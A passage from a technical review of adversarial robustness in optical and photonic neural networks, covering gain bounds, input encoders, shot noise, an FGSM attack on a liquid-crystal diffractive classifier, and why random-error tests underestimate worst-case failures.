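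An amplifier with a power gain of G multiplies fields by √G, so a gain of 100 can cut the guaranteed edit by a factor of ten. Equal gain or loss across all outputs does no real harm, but amplifying only the patterns that distinguish one class from another makes the classifier more sensitive to edits that resemble those patterns.

Electronic layers between optical ones have the same effect, since they can multiply, subtract and retransmit a signal at any strength. Brau and colleagues note that multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a valid but usually very pessimistic bound for the whole network. In a system with such layers, like the vowel chip, the passivity of the optics alone does not limit how much an input edit can change the final output.

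Energy conservation limits the effect of an edit only if the device is linear as well as passive. In a linear device, the edit passes through as if it were alone. This is no longer true once light at one point changes how the device transmits light at another. *Nonlinear unitary circuits for photonic neural networks* (2024) proposes circuits that preserve the total power of any input but not the inner products between inputs, so two nearly identical inputs can each keep all their power and still come out further apart than they went in.

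### Networks trained to have a bounded gain

Energy conservation does not limit the gain of a digital network, so researchers have to impose a limit. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, calculated a lower bound on the size of a successful edit from a network's Lipschitz constant and its margins, then trained networks to increase that bound. Others keep the gain of each layer close to 1. Brau and colleagues describe an early example, Parseval networks, in which a training penalty pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, the real-number equivalent of a unitary matrix. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) uses a network made entirely of layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so no edit with an L2 norm smaller than the margin divided by √2 can change the predicted class.

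Parseval networks use a penalty that makes their weight matrices only approximately orthogonal, and stricter ways to enforce orthogonality need extra computation during training. An interferometer mesh programmed with a unitary matrix has this property automatically, and optical losses can only reduce its gain.

A low gain gives little protection without large margins. Brau and colleagues point out that a network with a constant of 1, trained in the ordinary way, produces guarantees that are correct but close to zero. Training has to reward large margins. In their comparison on one small colour photograph, an edit with an L2 norm of about 0.07 reduced an ordinary network's margin from 10.2 to zero, while a network with bounded gain was provably safe against edits up to about 0.24.

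Kleshchenko and colleagues simulated an optical classifier in which a single particle scatters light from a handwritten digit towards ten detectors. Requiring the particle to be passive reduced accuracy, even with the same number of adjustable parameters, because training could no longer amplify the differences between classes. The passive version tolerated random errors in its matrix better, but that test does not show how it would respond to a deliberate edit of the input. They suggest multiplying the scores by a constant inside the training loss, which strengthens the training signal without physical gain.

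Using the digital approach, Hu and colleagues trained a network with the help of generated images, and it correctly classified 92.7% of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For 81.7% of the photographs, the network was correct and provably no edit with an L2 size of up to 36/255 could change its answer. At 108/255, the figure fell to 55.8%. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, an edit of 36/255 changes each value by only about two thirds of one 8-bit step. The guarantee is still useful because no future attack can overturn it, but it covers much smaller edits than most attack experiments use.

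### What the encoder can send

Intensity cannot be negative, so an attacker can only brighten a black pixel. A modulator cannot pass more light than it receives, so an attacker can only darken a fully white pixel. In a purely black and white image of a digit, each pixel can therefore change in only one direction. That is often the wrong direction for the attacker, so this restriction might remove about half of the useful changes. These limits do not make an optical network safer than a digital one, because pixel values in an image file have the same limits.

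How the encoder represents a pixel matters more. If the pixel value sets the light's intensity, the field is its square root. Raising a pixel from 0 to 0.01 changes the field by 0.1, but raising it from 0.81 to 0.82 changes the field by only 0.0055. Coherent optics respond to the field, so the same edit is 18 times as strong on the black pixel. The medical-image chip avoids this by writing its values onto the amplitude, and Kleshchenko and colleagues avoid it by writing theirs onto the phase, with black at 0 and white at half a cycle.

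The effect adds up quickly over a whole image. In the earlier example, the device requires a field edit of 0.082. For a digit with 100 white pixels and 684 black ones, the last column below gives the smallest edit size ε at which an attacker who may change every pixel can reach that total. Any attack with a smaller ε is certain to fail.

| The pixel value sets the light's | Field change, 0 to 0.01 | Field change, 0.81 to 0.82 | Smallest ε that might work |
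|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.1 | 0.0055 | 0.001 |
| Amplitude | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.029 |
| Phase | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.026 |

With intensity encoding, the guarantee covers edits only up to a quarter of one 8-bit step, so it is practically useless for a dark image. With the other two encodings, it covers edits up to six or seven steps. An actual attack may need a larger edit than these minimums, because the attacker controls only one number per pixel and cannot shape the field freely.

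Modulators leak light, which can weaken the effect of an edit to a dark pixel. A modulator's *extinction ratio* is the ratio of its brightest output to its darkest. At 100 to 1, a "black" pixel still has 1% of full intensity and a field of 0.1. Raising its value by 0.01 then changes the field by 0.041 instead of 0.1. If the device required the same change in field as before, the smallest ε in the first row would rise from 0.001 to about 0.008. But leakage also reduces contrast, so it may shrink the margins.

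Dimming the light in a simple interferometer with a phase shifter on one arm also shifts the light's phase, which can help an attacker. Starting from full brightness, a voltage change that dims the light by 1% alters the field by 0.1, compared with 0.005 for a modulator that changes only the amplitude. This makes white pixels as sensitive as black ones. An encoder can correct for the phase shift with a separate phase control, as the medical-image chip does.

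### Rounding to a few levels

Digital-to-analog converters can output only a limited number of levels. In the power model that Zhu and colleagues use to compare photonic processors, each additional bit doubles the converter's power. Their main comparison uses 8 bits, and they call the rising power needed for higher precision a "precision wall". An 8-bit encoder can reproduce every value in an ordinary image file, and therefore every edit to it. Dropping to 4 bits would cut the converter's power by a factor of 16 in this model and change what the attacker can do.

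A 4-bit encoder has 16 levels, spaced 17/255 apart. Suppose an attacker raises every pixel by 8/255. A pixel at 20/255 rounds to 17/255 before the edit and to 34/255 afterwards, so its encoded value rises by more than twice the attacker's change. A pixel at 10/255 rounds to 17/255 both times, so its encoded value stays the same. If the pixel values are evenly spread, about 47% of the encoded values rise by a full step and the rest do not change.

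On average, therefore, the encoder passes on the whole edit but concentrates it in fewer pixels, which increases its L2 size by nearly half. An attacker who knows the thresholds can change only the pixels that are about to cross one. Those pixels need to move by an average of just 4.5/255 to produce the full effect.

Pure black and white pixels are different because they sit exactly on a level. A 4-bit encoder leaves them unchanged after an edit of 8/255 but moves them by 17/255 after an edit of 9/255. It would therefore fully protect a black-and-white digit from the smaller edit and almost double the larger one. Testing such a device at only one edit size could be badly misleading. The effect is most extreme in a panel whose pixels can only be on or off.

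An input device can have many levels and still set them inaccurately. *Inverse-designed nanophotonic neural network accelerators* describes chips whose inputs were set by adjusting a voltage between 1.1 and 5 volts in steps of 3 millivolts, which gives about 1,300 settings, or more than 10 bits. The light that reached the optics still differed from the intended values by an average of 0.028 for handwritten digits and 0.031 for medical images, apparently on a scale where the largest input is 1. These errors are about as large as the common test edit of 8/255. An attacker's edit can still work when the errors are larger than the edit, because independent errors partly cancel out.

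### Counting photons

Even a perfectly steady beam of light delivers a slightly different number of photons in each measurement, a variation called *shot noise*. If a detector receives N photons on average, the count typically varies by about √N, so the relative error is larger in dim light.

Suppose two regions receive 1,000 and 900 photons on average. The difference is 100, and shot noise gives it a standard deviation of about √1900, or 44. The brighter region gets the higher count about 99% of the time. With averages of 100 and 90, the ratio is the same, but the brighter region gets the higher count only about 77% of the time. This kind of error is hard to avoid in designs that use very little light. *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) simulates one such design, with passive linear optics followed by single-photon detectors.

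Repeating the measurement makes the device more likely to pick the region that receives more light on average. Ten readings at 100 and 90 photons add up to about 1,000 and 900, which brings the reliability back to 99%. But if an attacker has reversed the averages to 90 and 100, the same ten readings make the device wrong 99% of the time instead of 77%. Shot noise therefore does not protect a device from an attacker who can push the averages well past a tie, although an edit that barely reaches a tie will succeed only half the time.

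A reliable reading can also coexist with extreme sensitivity. By the bound for coherent light, bringing regions with 1,000 and 900 photons level takes a field edit of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{1000} - \sqrt{900}}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.15$$

in units where the square is a number of photons. The edit could carry as little energy as 1.3 photons and, through interference, still move about 50 photons out of one region and 50 into the other. A device that gives the same answer in 99 readings out of 100 may therefore be only a photon or so away from giving a different one. Using ten times as much light raises this minimum to 13 photons, but that is the same fraction of the input as before.

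Random noise can support a guarantee if it enters before the classifier. In *randomised smoothing*, which Brau and colleagues also describe, a computer classifies many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise, and takes a majority vote. If the noise on each value has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the top two classes win 99% and 1% of the runs, no edit with an L2 norm below 0.23 can change the vote. So many runs require a lot of computation on a digital network, which might matter less on fast optical hardware. The encoder's own noise could supply the randomness if it were Gaussian and independent from run to run. Shot noise arises at the detectors, after the edit has passed through the optics, so the guarantee does not directly apply to it. The guarantee also does not cover calibration errors that are the same in every run.

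## Attacking a diffractive network made of liquid-crystal panels

An encoder with two levels lets an attacker change each pixel in only one way, from dark to bright or from bright to dark. In *Physics-aware Complex-valued Adversarial Machine Learning in Reconfigurable Diffractive All-optical Neural Network*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked a diffractive network whose encoder was of this kind. They built the network on an optical bench, used a simulation of it to compute edited images, and sent some of those images through the real device. *Laser & Photonics Reviews* published a version as *Physics-Aware Machine Learning and Adversarial Attack*.

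The network uses liquid-crystal panels instead of printed layers like those of Lin and colleagues. The panels work like small computer displays without a backlight. A computer sets the grey level of each pixel and keeps it fixed while the network classifies images.

### The bench

A green laser beam (532 nm) passes through four panels in a row and lands on a camera. The first panel displays the input image, and the other three hold the trained patterns. Neighbouring panels are 27.94 cm apart, and the last panel is the same distance from the camera.

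Each panel pixel is 36 micrometres wide, and the image fills a square of 100 × 100 pixels. Diffraction spreads the light from one pixel about 4 mm to either side, more than the width of the whole image, by the time it reaches the next panel. Each trained panel therefore uses an area of 260 × 260 pixels to catch light from the edges.

A liquid-crystal pixel rotates the polarisation of light by an amount that depends on the pixel's voltage. Polarisers on either side of the panel turn this rotation into a change in brightness, a change in phase, or both. Chen and colleagues set the polarisers around the first panel for strong contrast between bright and dark, and the others for a wide range of phase, which also changes the brightness somewhat.

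The camera image has three detector regions of 10 × 10 pixels, one per class, and the brightest region determines the predicted class. The network therefore distinguishes between only three classes at a time, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

### Training on the panels as measured

Each of a panel's 256 grey levels produces a particular combination of brightness and phase. Chen and colleagues measured the brightness with a photodiode. To measure phase, they sent the laser through two narrow slits, kept one half of the panel at level 0 and stepped the other half through the remaining levels. The interference fringes on the camera moved as the phase changed.

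Training then has to pick one of the 256 levels for each of the 67,600 pixels on a panel. This is awkward for gradient methods because there are no values between one level and the next. Chen and colleagues used a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which gives every pixel a probability for each level. The simulation uses a single level per pixel to calculate the output, but a smooth blend of all 256 to compute the gradient. Training can then shift the probabilities towards better levels, and the final choices go directly onto the panels.

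*Bridging Light with Deep Learning* (Li, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes the same attack, compares this method with simpler ones in simulations of panels with 8 to 16 levels. One simpler method grouped a trained network's weights into a few values, but moving those values to levels the panel could produce cut accuracy by more than 27%. Networks trained on the real levels from the start classified about 98% of handwritten digits correctly.

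### A simulation that matches the light

Even with accurate panel measurements, Chen and colleagues' first simulation did not match the hardware. It calculated the spread of light between panels with a common shortcut based on Fourier transforms. In the simulation, a trained network focused a handwritten 1 into a sharp spot, but the same panel settings produced a random-looking pattern in the lab.

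They suggest two causes. The shortcut treats opposite edges of the calculation area as joined, so light that leaves on one side re-enters on the other. It also assigns a single phase to the light from each pixel, although a pixel is about 68 wavelengths wide. Their replacement method integrates the light over the area of each pixel, and networks trained with it produced the predicted patterns in experiments. The panels also had to be aligned to within a few pixels.

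An attacker needs the simulation to match the device as much as the engineer does. Gradients from the first simulation would have been computed for a network that differed from the physical one. The attack is adaptive because it computes the edits in a simulation built from measurements of the device, although the device does not run during that computation. An attacker who stole only the grey levels would still need the response curves and the layout of the bench.

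### Choosing which pixels to flip

The system enlarges each 28 × 28 image to 100 × 100 and makes every pixel either bright or dark, with the threshold at half brightness. A bright pixel passes about 1,000 times as much light as a dark one, so if the bright field has an amplitude of 1, the dark field's is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. The two levels also differ in phase, by an amount Chen and colleagues take to be half a cycle, which makes the bright field −1. The half-cycle figure is an estimate from matching diffraction patterns, and differences down to 0.3 of a cycle gave similar patterns.

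The attack is a version of FGSM for complex numbers, which describe both the amplitude and the phase of light:

1. The simulation classifies the image and computes the loss for the correct class.
2. It works backwards through the three trained panels to find the gradient of the loss at each input pixel. Each entry has a real and an imaginary part.
3. The attack keeps only the real part, because of the way the panel encodes the image.
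4. It flips each pixel where the real part is positive.
5. A mask protects the bright pixels of the original figure, so the attack can only turn background pixels from dark to bright.

The rule in step 4 appears to have the wrong sign. A positive real part means that the loss rises with the real part of the field, but flipping a pixel from 0.03 to −1 lowers the real part of the field and so, to a first approximation, lowers the loss. The attack would then flip the pixels that help the network. Li describes the input phase as zero, which would make a bright pixel +1 and the rule correct. The two conventions would be hard to tell apart on the bench, because reversing the sign of the whole field leaves every intensity on the camera unchanged, and the conventions otherwise differ only in the faint light from dark pixels.

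The attack has no stated limit on the number of pixels it flips, whichever sign the code used. Suppose a digit covers 1,300 of the 10,000 pixels and the real part is positive at half of the rest. The attack then adds about 4,350 bright pixels, more than three times as many as the digit has. Each changes by nearly the full range, so the edit size ε is about 1. According to Chen and colleagues, people can still recognise the edited images. The mask helps because it keeps the original digit intact.

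The attacker also needs to control the 100 × 100 pattern on the panel. Someone who could edit only the 28 × 28 file could not produce such fine detail. Brightening a black area of the file would also have no effect until that area passed half brightness.

### Accuracy in simulation

Chen and colleagues trained a separate network for each set of three classes. Li adds one more set of digits, 6, 7 and 9.

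| Classes | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 1, 2, 7 | 98% | 44% |
| Digits 0, 1, 2 | 98% | 63% |
| Digits 0, 3, 7 | 98% | 81% |
| Digits 0, 5, 9 | 97% | 77% |
| Digits 1, 5, 8 | 95% | 41% |
| Digits 3, 4, 5 | 93% | 49% |
| Digits 6, 7, 9 | 95% | 60% |
| Trousers, pullovers, sneakers | 97% | 72% |

The damage varies widely. Two of the digit networks fall to within about ten percentage points of chance accuracy, while another still classifies four in five images correctly. The three networks that had to recognise a 0 keep the most accuracy, but with only seven digit networks, this may be a coincidence.

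For the digits 1, 2 and 7, the attack made the network misclassify many 1s and 7s as 2s but did not affect the 2s. The mask may be part of the reason, because a 2 usually has more bright pixels than a 1 or a 7, and it may be easier to imitate the fuller shape when the attack can only add light. Among the clothes, the attack substantially reduced accuracy only on the sneakers, which it pushed towards the pullover class. Sneakers are a third of the images, so a 25-point loss of accuracy means the network misclassified up to about three quarters of them.

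Chen and colleagues do not compare these results with the effect of flipping the same number of background pixels at random. Flipping that many pixels at random might also lower accuracy considerably, so it is unclear how much the gradient contributed to the attack.

### What happened on the bench

Chen and colleagues describe the attack as an experimental demonstration, but Li calls the accuracies before and after the attack "emulation results". Chen and colleagues label only one table of classifications as measured, and it covers unedited digits. The bench classified 95% of those correctly, the same as the simulation. They list the digits as 0, 1 and 7 in the text but as 1, 2 and 7 in the caption.

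The evidence that the attack works on the bench comes from selected images. With an edited 1, most of the light moved from the region for 1 to the region for 2, as the simulation had predicted. The network also classified an edited 7 as a 2, and it still classified an edited 2 as a 2.

The results for clothing were less clear-cut. The edits reduced the share of light in the sneaker region, but in some cases that region remained the brightest, so the network still classified the image correctly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the conversion to pure black and white, which distorts the clothes, and to the low overall light intensity of the edited images. Li instead shows an edited image of trousers that the network classified as a pullover in both simulation and physical experiment.

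These examples show that a computed edit can still work despite the errors of a real optical system. How often it does is unknown, because nobody reports the bench's accuracy on a full set of edited images. The 44% accuracy for digits is therefore a prediction about the bench. It could be too low if alignment errors spoil some of the edits, or too high if the bench has smaller margins than the simulation.

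### Smaller edits did more damage

The attack began as a simulation with grey-scale inputs, in which ε could vary. In *Late Breaking Results*, a two-page paper from the 2021 Design Automation Conference, Li and Yu attacked a three-layer diffractive network that recognised all ten digits. Their work preceded the attack on a mesh that Jiao and colleagues posted in 2022. The network classified 95.4% of unedited digits correctly, but its accuracy fell to roughly 20% at ε = 0.1.

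Larger edits then became less effective. When the attack changed only the real part of the input, accuracy began to recover once ε passed 0.3, and it reached 50.4% at ε = 1. The network was no safer at ε = 1, because an attacker with a larger limit can still use the smaller edits. FGSM gets weaker because it always takes the largest step allowed.

Li and Yu attribute the recovery mainly to clamping, which keeps each pixel within its physical range, but interference is a more likely cause. Clamping explains why the accuracy stays at 50.4% for any ε above 1, since every pixel with a nonzero gradient is then fully dark or fully bright. But it would not produce a recovery in a linear classifier, whose loss keeps rising as pixels move further in the harmful direction.

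Suppose the field in the correct region is 1 and each edited pixel subtracts 0.01. After 100 edits the region is dark. After 200 the field is −1, and the region is as bright as at the start. After 300 the field is −2, and the region is four times as bright as at the start. The gradient at the original image doesn't show this reversal, because it describes only the effect of the first small changes.

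The binary attack on the panels takes steps of about this maximum size, so it probably overshoots too. A stronger attack would flip the few pixels with the most useful gradients, recompute the gradient, and repeat until the class changed. It would use far fewer flips and probably push accuracy below 44%.

Depth may also affect how easily an attack succeeds. To test how decisively simulated networks chose between the ten digits, Li converted the region intensities into shares adding up to 100%, took five percentage points from the winning class and spread them over the other nine. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 66.1% with three layers, but only from 97.9% to 97.7% with five, so the three-layer network had a small margin on about a third of the images. No one has attacked the two networks side by side, so it is unclear whether the deeper network's larger margins would stop an attacker.

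### Does the diffractive network fail differently?

Chen and colleagues also attacked two digital networks with FGSM: a *multilayer perceptron*, in which every input feeds every unit of the next layer, and a *convolutional network*, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They gave all three networks 260 × 260 images to make the comparison fair, and recorded which class each network chose before and after the attack.

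On the digits 1, 2 and 7, the attack pushed the perceptron's answers towards 2 and the convolutional network's towards 1. Chen and colleagues describe the diffractive network's behaviour as distinctly different from both, and suggest that diffraction does something more complicated than imitate an ordinary neural network.

This comparison shows which classes the errors fall into, but not which network resists attack better. A network whose errors all fall into class 2 could be harder or easier to fool than one whose errors are spread evenly. Measuring resistance would require the same number of flips for each network and an attack strong enough that no network withstands it only because a step overshot.

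The difference in which wrong class each network favors is also uncertain. In the main attack, with 100 × 100 images, the diffractive network misclassified 1s and 7s as 2s, just as the perceptron did with larger images. The favored class may therefore depend on image size or the particular training run. Li adds to the uncertainty by describing the comparison as using 100 × 100 images for all three networks.

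As with the simulated mesh, a digital copy that computed the same scores as the optical network would be no easier to fool, so even a consistent difference would not be due to light itself.

### Edits to phase alone

Coherent optics also respond to phase, which a person looking at the input cannot see. If an attacker changed only the phase of each input pixel, the input would look the same however large the edit was, and the edit size measured from pixel brightness would be zero. Chen and colleagues suggest such attacks for systems that encode their inputs in both amplitude and phase.

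Li and Yu tested what they call a phase attack, which was the least effective of their three versions at small ε. However, it adds its edit to the imaginary part of the field, which can change the amplitude as well as the phase. Adding 0.1i to a black pixel gives it an amplitude of 0.1 and makes it brighter, whereas a true phase change would not affect a pixel that emits no light. They also let the imaginary part rise to π, at which point a pixel would emit about ten times as much light as a white pixel should. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well the physical attack they propose, which uses a transparent film of varying thickness, would work.

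Phase edits made with real optical hardware have fooled digital classifiers. In *Light Lies*, Kim, Kim and Song (2021) put a light modulator inside a camera system and used gradients to find phase settings that caused misclassification with little visible distortion. *Black box phase-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers* extends the method to attackers who see only the classifier's final scores. A camera sensor records intensity but not phase, so these attacks edit the light in the *Fourier plane*, where a phase change alters the brightness of the final image. In a diffractive network, the attacker could edit the phase at the input itself, because the network's optics would turn that edit into a change in brightness at the detectors.

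### Work since 2022

A limited search up to October 2026 found no later gradient attack on the inputs of a purely diffractive or metasurface classifier. A *metasurface* is a flat sheet whose structures, each smaller than a wavelength, control the phase of light. The deepfake detector that combines diffractive and digital processing was tested only against black-box attacks. In 2024, Lu and colleagues still described the adversarial robustness of photonic analog accelerators as unexplored.

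Recent papers on diffractive classifiers use "robustness" to mean resistance to accidental errors. *Metasurface-empowered freely-arrangeable multi-task diffractive neural networks with weighted training* (2025) simulates shifted layers and random phase noise. *Robust class-gated single-pixel diffractive optical neural network with random-aberration-aware training* (2026) adds random phase errors during training. In simulated tests with these errors, its network reached about 90% accuracy on digits and 80% on clothes.

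Random errors are rarely in the most damaging direction, so these tests reveal little about deliberate edits. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) makes a similar point about errors in a simulated wave-based device.

Sensitivity to misalignment affects how hard an attack would be. In *Meta-Optics-Based Diffractive Learning Machine for Angle-Multiplexed Multi-Task Processing* (2026), moving one of five metasurface chips by about 10 micrometres cut accuracy on digits from 99% to 7.8%. An attacker whose simulation had the same chip 10 micrometres out of place would probably get useless gradients. The liquid-crystal panels tolerated sideways errors of a few pixels, or roughly 100 micrometres. The metasurface system recovers by retraining a small digital network behind the optics, which takes 26.6 seconds, including capturing new images. An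 edit computed before the retraining would be a transfer attack on a slightly different classifier.

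## Photonic chips tested with random errors

As with diffractive classifiers, researchers usually test the robustness of photonic chips by adding random errors and measuring accuracy again. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 each tested a design this way, but none also tested adversarial inputs.

### Shifting the input phases of a fabricated chip

*Inverse-designed nanophotonic neural network accelerators for ultra-compact optical computing* describes both the medical-image chip and a smaller one that classifies handwritten digits. The smaller chip directs light from ten inputs to ten outputs in an area of silicon measuring 20 by 20 micrometres. In simulation, the designs classified 97.8% of digits and 99.1% of medical images correctly. Sved and colleagues, who built the chips, measured 89% accuracy on 100 digits and 90% on 60 medical images. With only 60 images, the medical-image chip's true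 accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 96%.

A small heater sets the phase of each input before the light reaches the patterned region. To test robustness, Sved and colleagues started from the phases that gave the best classification and added random shifts of up to half a cycle in either direction. They report that accuracy stays robust despite large shifts, but they give no accuracy figure for the shifted inputs. Their plots show only images that the chip still classified correctly, so the failure rate is unknown. The plots include one example image from each set, with shifts averaging 0.89 and 1.18 radians in magnitude. Shifts spread evenly over the full range would average 1.57 radians, so the shifts in both examples are smaller than is typical.

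Sved and colleagues attribute the robustness to the amplitude encoding, which lets the strongest inputs decide the class. This is plausible, because a single strong input produces the same output intensities whatever its phase. But if a few strong inputs decide the class, an attacker could change their amplitudes instead, which the test did not cover.

This test is closer to an attack than the other two because it disturbs the input, not the hardware. But an attacker with access to the heaters would choose the phase shifts rather than leave them random. Suppose each of the medical-image chip's 15 inputs would alone deliver one unit of power to the same wrong exit. With random phases, the contributions mostly cancel, and the exit receives 15 units on average. If the attacker aligns the phases, the same light delivers 15², or 225, units.

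### Laser noise and drifting weights

In *Comparative Robustness of Mach–Zehnder and Microring Photonic Matrix Multipliers*, Falkenberg (2026) simulated two kinds of optical weight: Mach–Zehnder modulators and *microrings*, tiny loops of waveguide that remove light close to their resonant wavelength. Falkenberg used each kind to run two networks trained on CIFAR-10. The four-layer convolutional network classified 79.5% of unedited images correctly, and the deeper ResNet-8 classified 70.0% correctly.

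Falkenberg then disturbed the simulated hardware in two ways, separately and together:

- The laser's power fluctuated by 0.5% to 20%.
- The weights drifted, as they might when the chip warms up. For each image, the simulator multiplied all the weights feeding one output by the same random factor, with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 20%.

Falkenberg plots the resulting accuracies without tabulating them and concludes that both kinds of weight stay useful at some settings, but sets no general limit on acceptable noise or drift. At least one plot uses 200 images per point, so chance alone would typically shift each accuracy in it by about three percentage points.

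Neither disturbance resembles an attack. When one laser feeds every channel, a fluctuation brightens or dims all the inputs by the same factor, whereas an attacker would brighten some and dim others. The fluctuation scales all the class scores in a layer equally, so it cannot change which class is highest unless the network adds constants to the scores. Another weakness of the drift test is that it compares the two devices by applying the same kind of random factor to both, ignoring how each responds to heat.

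### Fabrication disorder in a convolutional network

Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal (2026), in *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training*, simulated a network that does nearly all its computation with light, including the nonlinear steps. The network has 1,796 adjustable parameters and classifies handwritten digits. They trained a digital copy to 97.45% accuracy, then transferred its phase settings to a simulator of the hardware.

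Ranjan and colleagues then added four flaws at once: light loss in the waveguides, a loss of 0.2 decibels in each interferometer, heat leaking between neighbouring phase shifters, and random phase errors with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05 radians. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, from 84.96% to 83.54%, which looks like good evidence for the "inherent robustness" they claim.

The network's accuracy had already fallen 12.5 points, to 84.96%, when it moved from the digital copy to flawless simulated hardware, even though Ranjan and colleagues say that the two agree to within 10⁻¹⁵. They do not explain this loss. Further training on the flawed hardware then raised accuracy by 11 points, to 94.49%. Most of that gain must have come from repairing something other than the four flaws, so it is hard to tell how much the flaws would reduce the accuracy of a network that worked properly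 to begin with.

The extra training used a method that would also suit an attacker. It shifts all 1,796 parameters at once in a random direction, measures the loss, then shifts them the opposite way and measures again. Averaging eight such pairs gives a rough gradient from 16 runs, whereas changing the parameters one at a time takes 3,592. An attacker could use the same procedure on a 784-pixel image to get a rough gradient from 16 runs of the device, instead of the 785 needed when changing one pixel at a time.

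### How much further a chosen edit goes

For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the gap between a random edit and a calculated one. Suppose the n weights that determine the margin come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and an edit moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε.

The average magnitude of a Gaussian weight is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so a calculated edit shifts the margin by about εσn√(2/π). The shift from a random edit has a standard deviation of only εσ√n. Dividing one by the other gives

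$$\frac{\varepsilon\sigma n\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

For 784 pixels the ratio is about 22. It was 28 in the earlier mesh example, where the two classes' weights differed by the same amount at every pixel. The ratio is lower with Gaussian weights because many of them are close to zero, and an attacker gains little by changing the corresponding pixels.

With σ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the attacker shifts the margin by 3.1, while a random edit typically shifts it by 0.14. If an image has a margin of 0.6, a random edit of this size would change its class about once in 110,000 tries, so a test of 10,000 such images would most likely record no errors. The attacker could change the class with an ε of only 0.019, about five steps in 8-bit pixel value.

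Running more random trials helps very little. The most damaging of 1,000 random edits typically has 3.2 times the effect of a single one, and the worst of a million has 4.9 times the effect, both well short of 22. The number of inputs matters much more. The ratio is only about 3 for 15 inputs but 44 for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Random tests are therefore least misleading on devices with few inputs.

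*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) contains a proof of a similar result for the L2 distance. Let d be the number of inputs and p the chance of misclassification that an engineer is willing to accept. A linear classifier then tolerates random noise that is larger than the smallest adversarial edit, on average, by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/p)}}$$

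With 784 inputs and p = 1%, the factor is 8.6. The paper relates this to the large gap Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found between random and adversarial edits in neural networks. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the comparison to other distances, including L-infinity. Its formula assumes a randomly oriented class boundary and a very large number of inputs, but an estimate based on it came close to the robustness measured in experiments.

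### Searching for the worst device

Random testing also underestimates worst-case error when the hardware varies instead of the input. In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (October 2026), Roy and colleagues simulated a network with four optical layers that predicts physical quantities, such as the pressure in a fluid. They therefore measured its prediction error rather than its accuracy.

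Each layer has eight properties that a manufacturer can control only to within a tolerance. For example, a patterned mask may sit up to 0.3 pixels out of place, and a lens may be slightly out of focus. Together the four layers have 32 such properties. A device is within tolerance if all 32 are. Roy and colleagues trained 120 models, covering four tasks, six training methods and five random starting points, and looked for bad devices in two ways:

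1. They drew 1,000 devices at random from within the tolerances and recorded the largest error.
2. They searched for the device with the largest error, using several methods that included PGD. Here PGD adjusts the 32 hardware properties in the way that an attacker would adjust pixels.

In all 120 models, the search found a device with a larger error than any of the 1,000 random devices. Its error was 1.08 to 3.10 times that of the worst of the first 200 random devices (median 1.79), and 1.06 to 2.71 times that of the worst of all 1,000. The smallest differences are trivial. In one model, the worst of the first 200 random devices had an error of 0.500%, compared with 0.541% for the device the search found.

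A search should find worse devices than random sampling, and this one also had more attempts, with 16,256 evaluations per model. Roy and colleagues therefore gave random sampling the same number of evaluations in 24 of the models, and the device the search found still had 1.21 to 2.26 times the error. They also drew 100,000 random devices for each of four models, and none was as bad as the one the search found. Simulated devices have small random flaws, which the search held constant. When they replaced those flaws with new random ones, the settings the search found still did worse than the worst of 200 random devices in 116 of the 120 models.

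For many models trained on randomly flawed devices, the worst device was almost perfectly aligned and had the least blurring between pixels that the tolerances allowed, although its contrast was the lowest allowed. Perhaps those models had adapted to the usual flaws and did badly without them. Average error was a poor indicator of the worst device's error. When Roy and colleagues widened the tolerances from a quarter of their standard values to double, the average error rose by at most 75%, while the error of the worst device found by the search rose 2.6- to 8.1-fold.

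The inputs in these experiments were clean throughout. The factor of up to three therefore does not measure how much damage an input attack would do to an optical network, and it applies only to simulated hardware with assumed tolerances. It is evidence that random sampling can miss what a search finds. The gap may be modest because there are only 32 properties to adjust. As a rough guide, Roy and colleagues suggest that the worst of D properties exceeds the worst of N random draws by a factor of

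$$\sqrt{\frac{3D}{2\ln N}}$$

if all the properties contribute equally and their effects simply add up. This gives 3.0 for 32 properties and 200 draws. For 784 pixels it would give 15.

Attacks on inputs can do much more harm. Roy and colleagues cite their earlier work on fully digital models of the same general kind, in which they searched for damaging changes to a few input values. Those changes raised the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%.

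Analog memory chips have many more values to adjust, since every stored weight can be slightly wrong. Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, summarise a search for the most harmful combination of small weight errors. Each error stayed within the limits that the chip's programming procedure enforces, yet the worst combination pushed the misclassification rate close to 100% on the networks tested. In 100,000 random trials, the rate never came close to this, although the average had stabilised and looked reliable.

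Roy and colleagues also continued training some models on a mixture of random devices and devices found by searching, much as digital networks can train on adversarial inputs. For every task and starting point, this gave a lower worst-device error than the other five training methods. It reduced that error by 13% to 44%, depending on the task, compared with extra training on random devices alone.

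### What random tests do establish

Random testing is a sensible way to predict how a device will behave in ordinary use, because dust, heat and manufacturing errors are not chosen to cause the most damage. It also gives failure rates with known confidence. If none of 1,000 random devices fails, the true failure rate is probably below 0.37%, at the 95% confidence level that Roy and colleagues use.

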